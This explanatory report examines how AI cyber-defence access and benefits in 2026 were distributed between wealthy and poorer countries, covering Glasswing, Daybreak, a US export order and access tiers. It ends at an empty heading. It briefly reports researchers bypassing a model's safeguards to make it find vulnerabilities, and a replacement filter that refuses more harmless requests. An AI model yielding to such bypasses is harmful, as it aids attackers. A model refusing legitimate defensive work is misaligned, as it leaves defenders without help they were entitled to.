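# Fairness in the distribution of AI safety benefits between wealthy and poorer countries

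## What counts as a safety benefit, and how it reaches a country

Work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) produces protection as well as danger. Fairness in distributing AI safety benefits is a governance problem about whether that protection reaches poorer countries, what richer countries and AI companies owe them, and who should pay when AI-enabled attacks harm people who had no part in building the systems. AI-enabled attacks are cyberattacks or online frauds in which AI did a material part of the work. The problem became a practical one in 2026, when developers gave some of their strongest models to chosen organisations before anyone else, as Anthropic did for cyber defence in Project Glasswing.

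General-purpose AI systems write text and computer code, answer expert questions and increasingly operate computers on their own. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed evidence published before December 2025 and put the weekly users of leading systems at 700 million or more. Over half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The report sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects such as lost jobs. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, which require skills that defenders also use. At the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, and some that nobody had planted. The report left open whether attackers or defenders gain more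 from such systems.

A safety benefit is anything AI developers or their partners produce that lowers a country's risk of harm from AI or from attacks made with it. A donated tool that sits unused in a ministry does not count, because it does not lower that risk.

### A hospital and five channels

A hypothetical district hospital in a low-income country keeps its patient records in OpenEMR, a free medical record system whose code anyone may read and change. It sends disease counts to the health ministry through DHIS2, a free health-data platform that reached 133 countries in 2025, according to DHIS2's *HISP Centre releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its only technician also looks after the printers. AI safety work could protect this hospital through five channels.

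The most familiar safety benefit is a patch, a software update that removes a vulnerability, which is a flaw an attacker can use. In April 2026 the security company AISLE (2026) announced that its AI analyser had found 39 vulnerabilities in the medical software OpenEMR, which by its count serves more than 100,000 medical providers and 200 million patients in 34 languages, many of them in under-resourced settings. SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* attributes most of them to missing or faulty checks on what a user may do. Two of the worst let anyone with a login insert commands into the database and steal data from it. OpenEMR's maintainers patched all 39. The gain is easy to overstate. AISLE's headline called 38 of the flaws critical when only two had that rating, and SecurityWeek found no public report of anyone exploiting an OpenEMR flaw against a real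 clinic. Attackers more often get into hospitals by broader routes.

A hospital can install the OpenEMR fixes without anyone's permission, but it needs someone who notices them, a backup in case the update goes wrong, and a version of the software that the maintainers still support. Its safety can also depend on the other software it already runs. NVD's *CVE-2026-40075* (2026), an entry in the US government's public catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in OpenMRS, another free record system, that an attacker can exploit only if the server program underneath, Tomcat, is older than version 8.5.31. Hospitals with a newer Tomcat were safe from this flaw before anyone wrote the patch, while those with an older one need the patch and are probably also the least likely to install it.

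How much a country benefits from a patch therefore depends on its patched share, the fraction of affected systems on which someone has installed the patch. For software like OpenMRS, even the number of affected systems is hard to establish, because the project collects its site numbers largely by hand. Its count of facilities running version 3 rose from 13 in September 2023 to 3,006 in March 2025, with only 13 organisations supporting all of them. At an average of about 230 facilities per organisation, one competent support team could update hundreds of clinics, but if it lost its funding, all of them could be left without updates.

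The hospital could benefit more directly by using a defensive model itself to look for weak points in its network. Whether it can do so depends on the developer and sometimes on a government. Under restricted access, a model goes only to organisations that its developer chooses or a government permits. Verified access is open to any applicant who passes checks of identity and purpose. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities. Until OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, the hospital could not have bought access to it.

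The hospital might not have gained much, because a scan that returns forty findings gives the technician forty more jobs. OpenEMR's maintainers are better placed to act on the findings. AISLE gave them its tool, and they now catch flaws in new code before it ships. Giving access to the people who maintain shared software makes it safer for every clinic that runs it, which is a reason not to measure fairness by counting the countries with accounts. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, removes the need for a gatekeeper's permission, but running it takes hardware and expertise, and attackers can download it too.

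Early warnings tell a defender that a vulnerability exists or that an attack is under way. They usually travel through an incident response team, the national or sector body that handles cyberattacks. Dominioni and Hinkel (2025), in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, treat CSIRT, CERT and CIRT as labels for comparable work. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists 143 national teams worldwide. eTrade for all's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience in Developing Countries* gives a much bleaker count. Citing FIRST, the teams' global forum, it reports that in 2024 only five of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa, and 10 of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa, had at least one working team. The two counts are presumably based on different definitions of a team. A foreign company with a warning to pass on has no obvious contact in a country without a team.

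Whoever discovers a vulnerability decides who hears of it first. They have a decent reason to tell few people, since a public warning issued before a patch exists also informs attackers. Some exclusion is therefore unavoidable, and the fairness question is whether people are left out for security reasons or merely because they aren't the finder's customers or friends.

The safeguards inside AI products, by contrast, can protect the hospital without it buying anything. Providers train models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers that spot misuse such as attempts to generate malware, and block accounts that belong to known attackers. When a criminal gives up because a chatbot won't help, the hospital is safer even if it has never heard of the product, and no provider could exclude it from that benefit. But Bengio and colleagues note that an attacker with a capable open-weight model can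 work offline, where no provider can monitor the activity. Safeguards also protect the hospital's own staff when they use AI, such as a nurse checking a dose, but this benefit depends on which product the hospital can afford and how well the model handles the local language. Current models do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data.

Of the safety benefits, expertise in testing AI reaches the hospital least directly. Developers, universities and government institutes have learned how to test a model for dangerous abilities and ordinary failures. Some of this work takes place through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States promoted. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes joint tests of frontier models among the activities around the network. Anyone can read published results,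 but a skilled tester can work for only one employer at a time. The hospital benefits if its health ministry can judge whether a diagnostic assistant works on local patients before paying for it. Foreign test results can't settle that question, because performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict performance in use. Developing testing skills locally is one form of capacity-building, which means providing the funding, training and equipment that let a country protect itself.

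| Channel | Who controls it | Can they shut others out? | What the hospital must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches to shared software | Maintainers or the software company | Hardly, if the software is free; yes, if it is commercial | A supported version, a technician, backups |
| Use of a defensive model | The developer, sometimes a government | Yes | Staff who can act on findings, money, a connection |
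| Early warnings | Whoever finds the flaw, then the response team | Yes, and before a patch exists they often should | A working national or sector team that knows the hospital |
| Safeguards in AI products | The provider | Not from the effect on attackers; yes from the product | Nothing, or a product that works in the local language |
| Expertise in testing AI | Developers, institutes, universities | Not from published results; yes from people and models | A ministry or regulator with trained staff |

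### Why a patch is nearly a public good and model access is not

Economists classify goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep others out. A public good is one that use does not reduce and that nobody can be shut out of. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate as an example. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because they are open to all but shrink with use. A satellite network is a club good because one subscriber's use leaves no less for others, but its owner can refuse subscribers. An oil reserve is a private good because use depletes it and its owner can keep others out.

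For some years, people have classed AI safety with the climate as a public good. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues that nobody has to pay to benefit from the safe operation of a system, and that there is no limit to how many can benefit. Scientists meeting in Venice went further and called for the world "to recognize AI safety as a global public good", in a statement that Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces. They were concerned with loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. The description fits those risks because preventing a catastrophe protects everyone, but it fits the hospital's five channels much less evenly.

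A patch to free software comes close to being a public good, because copying it costs almost nothing and an open licence lets anyone take it. OpenMRS carries such a licence, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *OpenMRS* lists it as a verified digital public good. But each hospital has to use its own technician's time to install a patch. A hospital that doesn't install it can be worse off than before its release, because attackers can use the published patch to find the vulnerability. Bengio and colleagues report that state-linked groups have already used AI to analyse disclosed vulnerabilities. Vendors of commercial software may also reserve patches for paying customers, which makes those patches club goods, like any other subscription.

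Access to a frontier model is a club good because the developer can refuse anyone an account, while one user's session takes little from another's apart from the computing power it uses.

Public goods and club goods go wrong in different ways. Too little of a public good gets made. A company that invests in safety bears the whole cost and captures only part of the gain, as Blomquist and colleagues argue, so each party has reason to wait for someone else to pay. AISLE helped OpenEMR, but OpenEMR is also popular in the United States. A record system used only in poor districts might have waited longer, and public money for finding and fixing flaws would help there. With a club good, the problem is who gets access, on what terms, and who decides. Money alone will not help a country if the developer or the developer's government turns away that country's applicants.

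### Which countries count as poorer

The World Bank sorts economies into four income groups every July by gross national income per person in the previous year. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current thresholds. A low-income economy had $1,175 or less per person in 2025, a lower-middle-income economy between $1,176 and $4,635, and an upper-middle-income economy up to $14,375. From here on, "poorer countries" means those in the two lowest groups.

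Income groups have sharp cutoffs, but the differences between countries are gradual. World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) records that Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam left the lower-middle group in July 2026, so figures about poorer countries from 2025 may include them and later ones may not. Togo rose out of the low-income group mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which did not improve conditions such as the state of its hospitals' computers. The low-income group has shrunk from 30% of economies in 1987 to 11% of 218 now, or about two dozen.

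Two looser labels are common in the debate. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, use "Global South" as shorthand for regions in a structurally disadvantaged position in the world economy, and concede that it is not a precise geographical category. "Middle powers" is a diplomatic term for states with significant influence, but far less than the United States or China; Canada and South Korea are usual examples. Brazil, an upper-middle-income country, is often given both labels. Malawi, a low-income country, belongs to the Global South but is not considered a middle power. An agreement that opened frontier models to every middle power could therefore leave out every low-income country.

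### Three questions of fairness

Arguments about what the hospital is owed tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

How much protection each country gets is a question about distribution. The answer depends partly on the share of its systems that are patched, whether it has working response teams, and whether safeguards work in its local languages. One can ask this question without blaming anyone, just as one can ask how vaccines are distributed.

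Suppose an AI-enabled attack locks the hospital's records. The attacker is to blame, but a developer may also have released a model that made the attack easy, and a government may have approved it with little scrutiny. Blomquist and colleagues warn that talk of shared responsibility must not dilute the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have far more power over the outcome than anyone else. If they are right, the hospital may have a claim on those developers and states in particular, even if its country is otherwise well protected.

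A handful of companies and governments decide which models are released, when, and to whom. The OpenEMR case shows that receiving the benefits of safety work is different from having a say in it. A company with offices in San Francisco and Prague chose the software, found its flaws and helped to get them fixed. Clinics around the world could benefit, but nobody had asked them what they needed most. Formal bodies give poorer countries only slightly more say. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated experts to advise on their survey. Rwanda is the only low-income country among them, and the panel's role was to give technical feedback.

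## Who was given AI tools for cyber defence in 2026

Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran the main programmes that gave defenders early or less restricted access to frontier models in 2026. The US government vetted some of the users, and for 18 days in June it barred every foreign national from using two of Anthropic's models.

### Chosen partners, February to June

OpenAI began with a pilot that used identity checks, launched on 5 February for people whose legitimate security work kept triggering the safeguards on its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes access based on identity and trust, plus an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed a more permissive model. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits (prepaid use of its models) for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical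 infrastructure, but did not reserve any for particular countries.

On 7 April, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which gave organisations it had chosen access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides the company. Seven are large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), two are the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the others are the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, bringing the total to about 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source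 security organisations.

Once their credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. At that price, a year's income per person in a country at the upper limit of the low-income category, $1,175, would buy 9.4 million tokens of output.

The first known user abroad was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported on 16 April that British financial institutions would follow. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere lobbied for the model, or at least for a briefing on what Anthropic had found. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic reportedly agreed in mid-May to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial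 system. The EU then announced that it had been offered access to Mythos after talks, and OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access too. Chatham House described the rest of the world as excluded, but its commentary, published on 3 June, counted only the original partners, and Anthropic had quadrupled the programme by then.

### The 150 organisations of 2 June

Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on 2 June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), partners were selected because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. IDM, an Australian trade publication, reported that figure as if it applied to every partner, but Anthropic wrote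 "most", so it was not a cut-off. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Software used in many countries reaches that scale more easily than software used in only one. OpenEMR, the record system with 200 million patients by AISLE's count, would reach it. A system used only in Malawi could not, because the country has about 20 million people, even if an attack on the system would do severe harm there.

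Anthropic did not name the countries included in its expansion of access to Mythos, and IDM quotes the company as "not disclosing the specific organizations or the list of countries publicly". The list in circulation comes from the Financial Times article *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, which relied on one unnamed person. It includes Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and India. Anthropic declined to confirm the list.

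Thirteen of those fourteen countries are high-income. The other is India, which ACPE, a pharmacy-education body, lists as lower-middle-income in its copy of the official classifications, *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026). India is not among the six countries that the World Bank moved to a higher income group in July. It is therefore the only one of the world's about 70 poorer economies among the fourteen, although it has more people than the other thirteen combined. The Financial Times did not name any Indian organisation.

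The list may be incomplete. The new group included American companies, such as the login provider Okta, so the United States brings the count to 15 countries, the same number as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic said "more than 15", so at least one country may be missing, which could be Britain or one that nobody has reported.

The location of a partner's head office is also a poor guide to whom it serves. Anthropic wrote that most of the new organisations provide critical infrastructure to many countries beyond their own. The Financial Times reported that one of them was Swift, a payments network that banks in poorer countries also use. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

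### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the older Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

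Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for users in every country, including the United States.

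The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including some from other developers, could identify the same ones. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

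Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that, before the order, the department had treated remote use of software, without any transfer of code, as outside export control. It had published three opinions to that effect between 2009 and 2014. One of the two provisions invoked in the order concerns military intelligence users in countries of concern such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement applied to every foreign person in the world, so on paper even an Indian bank needed a licence. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

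American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the order, and Anthropic restored the model to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI began its restricted release of GPT-5.6 the same day. The department ended the order altogether on 30 June, 18 days after it took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

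Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. It is less clear whether Glasswing's foreign partners had access to Mythos 5 by then. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners. The next day the company announced that access to both models was back, but did not distinguish American partners from foreign ones.

### Access by application

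Over the following months, Anthropic moved from choosing its partners towards taking applications. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, announced that customers on its Enterprise plan could run Mythos 5 inside a code-scanning product. The product returns findings and suggested patches but does not let customers prompt the model directly. Security vendors would build the model into their own products in a similar way.

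The same announcement introduced the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. The fund has no published conditions on where recipients are based. Its priorities are patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating that work, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants. A hospital in a poorer country could benefit if a grant went to a project it relies on, but it could not use the credits to pay for its own technician.

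On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's models for people who pass its checks. The company's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
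| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Subscription | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, longer when demand is high | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Defense Access is the tier closest to verified access as defined earlier, and the one a hospital would want. An applicant needs a paid account, the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and their own photo ID. The organisation must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the passwords programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it must use phishing-resistant login and can no longer use long-lived keys.

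These requirements are routine for a bank but a substantial undertaking for a hospital with one technician. Anthropic offers two alternatives. Anyone can use its ordinary models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without joining the programme. A security firm with its own approval can also apply to do the work for a client as a managed service, and the hospital would then receive only the finished results.

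Applicants to the Red Team tier need more paperwork, much of it from professional bodies. A testing firm can qualify with full membership of FIRST, a recognised testing accreditation, or public credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A small firm with none of these needs a year-old business registration, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference.

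The programme's rules contain no list of eligible countries. In an earlier October version of the page, Anthropic said it considers the legal and regulatory environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone will divert the capabilities or compel access to them. It can therefore refuse an applicant partly because of the applicant's location, even if it has not declared that country ineligible. Anthropic's general terms also forbid use in certain regions, including China, and the company has objected to firms from those regions gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere.

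Members of Project Glasswing moved into the Specialized tier and did not need new approval for current models. New applicants must pass a review that Anthropic conducts with the US government, so a utility in Ghana that wanted to test its grid at this level would need the cooperation of a foreign company and a foreign government. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier because Defense Access covers their work.

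### OpenAI's billion dollars

OpenAI built up Daybreak, its larger programme for verified defenders. Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* describes a June expansion that gave select partners a specialised model and brought in security vendors. Daybreak's Blue level supports common defensive work with OpenAI's mainline models, and its Red level gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive tasks. By September, about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

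On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion, the largest sum in any of these programmes, to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a global commitment that starts in the United States. Support goes first to American water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits, maintainers of open-source software and other bodies with little money for security. OpenAI aimed to have the subsidy used up within six months and intended to extend the model to partner countries "in the coming weeks".

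Ukraine was the next partner government to be named. On 23 September, OpenAI offered it access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure, working with the Ministry of Digital Transformation. Ukraine has an unusually strong case for urgent help because Russia attacks both its networks and its power stations, and its national response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. However, it is an upper-middle-income country, so it is not one of the poorer countries.

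NATO also benefited. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, reports that the alliance was using up to 300 billion tokens a month through its communications agency and that OpenAI was also supporting allied governments. No NATO member is in the two lowest income groups.

OpenAI's ordinary service is available much more widely than Daybreak. OpenAI supports API access in countries including Afghanistan, Angola and Bangladesh. A developer in Angola can buy the standard models, but this does not show whether OpenAI would approve the same developer for Daybreak, or at what price.

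### What poorly funded American bodies were offered

Both companies accepted that many defenders can't pay, and made their most specific offers to American ones. In June, Anthropic announced up to $15 million in credits for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. StateScoop reported that smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each. If every recipient got that maximum, the credits would cover 150 governments.

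OpenAI's September offer has no such limit on numbers. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, federal bodies pay half the usual price for usage and no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. OpenAI extends the same terms to state, local and tribal governments, which brings the eligible workforce to about 23 million people (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). OpenAI will also approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price. The agreement runs for 27 months, to the end of 2028.

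OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American centre that shares threat information among state and local bodies, to train defenders in the public sector and the water industry and help them act on what the models find. OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance to the states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems.

| Offer in 2026 | Size | Who can receive it |
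|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cybersecurity grants, February | $10 million in credits | Teams that secure open-source software and critical infrastructure |
| Project Glasswing, April | Up to $100 million in credits; $4 million in donations | Chosen partners; open-source foundations |
| Anthropic's programme for state and local bodies, June | Up to $15 million in credits | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments |
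| Defender Advantage Fund, August | $35 million in credits | Organisations that secure open-source software |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September | $1 billion in subsidised access and support | US bodies first, partner countries later |
| OpenAI's government agreement, September | No licence fee, half-price usage | US federal, state, local and tribal governments |

None of the six offers reserves anything for low-income or lower-middle-income countries. Two are only for American governments. The grants for open-source software could help poorer countries indirectly, and an organisation there might win one, but the combined $45 million in credits is less than a twentieth of the Daybreak commitment. These figures are mostly for credits, which the companies value at their own prices, so the figures measure how much a recipient can use a model rather than what the gift costs the company.

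Public bodies with similar problems can be offered very different terms depending on their country. A rural county in Mississippi can get OpenAI's licence free, use the models at half price, receive automatic approval for Daybreak Blue once OpenAI has verified it, and apply to Anthropic for credits. A district health office in Angola can buy OpenAI's standard models at the standard price and apply for whatever verified access it can afford. If OpenAI keeps to its timetable, recipients will have used up the $1 billion by early March 2027, so a poorer country that joins late will depend on what American applicants have left or on a new commitment.

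## The case for restricting access at first

One can argue that rationing early access to frontier models in 2026 was fair to poorer countries, even though they got almost none of that access. On this view, a clinic in Malawi gains more when the company that makes its operating system gets a powerful model early than when the clinic gets its own account. Anthropic relied on much of this reasoning when it launched Project Glasswing.

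### The argument in steps

1. Attackers and defenders need the same skill. A model that can find a vulnerability for someone to fix can also find it for someone to exploit.
2. Developers cannot yet build safeguards that reliably stop attackers and let defenders through.
3. Attackers will have comparable models within months, whatever any one developer does.
4. A few vendors and open-source projects maintain the software that nearly everyone runs, so one fix from them can protect people in every country, including poor users.
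5. Each additional recipient is another place where the model can leak or someone can misuse it, and most recipients would protect far fewer people than those vendors do.

On this argument, a developer should give the model first to the maintainers of the most widely used software, then widen access as safeguards improve.

The first premise has good support. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video component used in many programs. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. Maintainers fixed these flaws, but a thief with the same model could have used them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that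 Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows vulnerability that was already public.

On the second premise, Anthropic conceded on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release of such a model. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public by routing all cybersecurity requests to an older model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This denies the new model's cyber capabilities to defenders as well as attackers. A developer that can't tell the two groups apart by their requests has to grant access based on users' identities.

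The fourth premise connects the argument to poorer countries, and it is the weakest. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, but finding a flaw in California does not protect anyone in Malawi until someone writes a patch and a technician installs it. Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching the flaws as the new bottleneck.

### Differential access

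Differential access is the broader policy idea of shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) say they helped coin the term in 2025, in work associated with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three became Glasswing partners eleven months later.

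Under the 2025 framework, a developer first grades a model's cyber skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). The developer treats the model according to its highest grade in any area, so one that scores 2 at some tasks and 5 at others counts as a 5. The developer then chooses among three approaches, which it can combine.

| Approach | When it applies | Who gets access | Main cost |
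|---|---|---|---|
| Promote | Low-risk skills, roughly those of open-weight models already in circulation | Everyone, with subsidies or practical help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage | Medium-risk skills | Users in tiers, with identity checks and monitoring | Slow administration, and a wider gap between rich and poor defenders |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk skills, such as those that would give a small group the power of a state | A few vetted defenders; others may get results, such as warnings about flaws | Most defenders are unprepared if an attacker gets a similar model |

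The framework also grades defenders by how much depends on them (criticality) and by how safely and competently they could use the model (maturity). Large cloud companies and makers of operating systems score high on both and get access first. Water and power operators that are critical but lack skilled staff are also a priority and get extra help. Independent security researchers come next.

A district hospital with one technician would probably score low on both measures and have to wait for access. A poorer country's incident response team could have a better claim, because a whole country may depend on it, but it would still have to meet a minimum standard of security. The team's location could also count against it, because under the framework, developers should consider an applicant's exposure to hostile states.

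Some supporters of differential access think programmes such as Glasswing are not enough. Ee and Kraprayoon say that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. They want governments to pay for finished tools and for engineers to install them, and argue that this work "cannot stop at national borders". Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the two companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and ask the US government to take the lead.

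### Counting people instead of countries

The head-start argument is about fairness because it gives every person's safety the same weight. If access went to one body per country, a resident of a country of one million would get a hundred times the weight of a resident of a country of a hundred million. When people are counted equally, a farmer in Malawi with a cheap phone counts as much as an executive in Seattle, and if the same vendor maintains the software on both phones, helping that vendor helps them both.

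Suppose a developer can give access to only one of two applicants. One is a software vendor with 100 million users. The other is a national agency in a poorer country that protects systems on which 5 million people depend. Assume that access would cut each person's yearly risk of serious harm from a cyberattack by one percentage point. Choosing the vendor would then spare a million people from serious harm each year, 20 times the 50,000 spared by choosing the agency, so by this measure the developer should choose the vendor.

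Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. What each applicant would do without the place also matters. The table uses invented numbers to show how the ranking changes.

| Assumptions | Vendor's score | Agency's score | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts once | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | Vendor |
| People in poorer countries count 25 times; the vendor has no users there | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 | Agency |
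| People in poorer countries count 25 times; 20 million of the vendor's users live there | 5,800,000 | 1,250,000 | Vendor |
| Everyone counts once; the vendor could get 96% of the benefit from another model, the agency none | 40,000 | 50,000 | Agency |
| People in poorer countries count 3 times; 20 million of the vendor's users live there; the vendor could get 90% of the benefit elsewhere, the agency none | 140,000 | 150,000 | Agency |

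Giving extra weight to the worse-off strengthens the agency's case less than one might expect. If at least 5 million of the vendor's users live in poorer countries, no weight is large enough to put the agency first, because every increase raises the vendor's score by at least as much as the agency's. This is probably the best argument for the head start. Prioritarians should often prefer the vendor too, provided its patches reach its poorer users.

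Substitutes are a bigger problem for the argument, because a large vendor can hire experts or buy a rival's model and the agency may be able to do neither. In the last row, the vendor can replace most of the benefit, so a modest weight of 3 is enough to put the agency ahead. But the agency also has to be able to use the findings. If its staff could act on only a tenth of them, its score in the fourth row would fall to 5,000 and the vendor would be ahead again.

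The comparison also assumes that there is only one place. Model access is a club good, so adding an agency to a programme of 200 organisations need not push a vendor out. Ranking organisations by how many people they would protect can justify serving the vendor first, but keeping the agency out requires the fifth premise, that its entry would add more risk of leaks and misuse than protection. Anthropic's two Glasswing announcements contain no estimate of that risk.

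### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that developers choose who gets access first by the number of people protected, because market size and alliances can decide it instead. Anthropic presented Glasswing partly as a security priority for democratic states, and added that the US and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues against confining these models to a few approved partners. Yet it gives priority to companies that can protect thousands or millions of users, and plans to extend access abroad with "trusted democratic allies and partners".

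Defenders of the head start can answer that market size is a reasonable stand-in for reach, since protecting a product with many customers protects many people. They can add that alliances matter because a hostile government could force a local organisation to hand over access. This answer is fairly convincing for vendors.

This argument works less well for national agencies. If an agency in Ghana met the same security requirements as one in Belgium, and Ghana's government posed no greater risk, Belgium's NATO membership would be no reason to serve the Belgian agency first. Counting customers also leaves out systems that only one poor country uses.

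Another complaint is that a head start has no agreed end. Axios reported that when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, it was working on a broader programme for vetted users but had no clear timeline. The company had tied wider release to better safeguards, and in October it opened applications for less restricted access. But Anthropic alone judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and each new model can start the wait again. An organisation that always gets access one generation late is permanently behind, even if each delay is short. A firmer rule would end the restriction on a model, at least for vetted defenders, once attackers can download an equivalent.

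The people left out also had no say in the decision. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposed objective identity checks instead. But OpenAI also limited its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers at first.

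Supporters of the head start reply that the need for speed and secrecy rules out wide consultation. Unpatched flaws must stay secret, but outsiders could comment on the selection criteria without learning about any vulnerabilities. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such large security projects. This would partly answer the objection if poorer countries had seats on that body.

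### The June forecast and what followed

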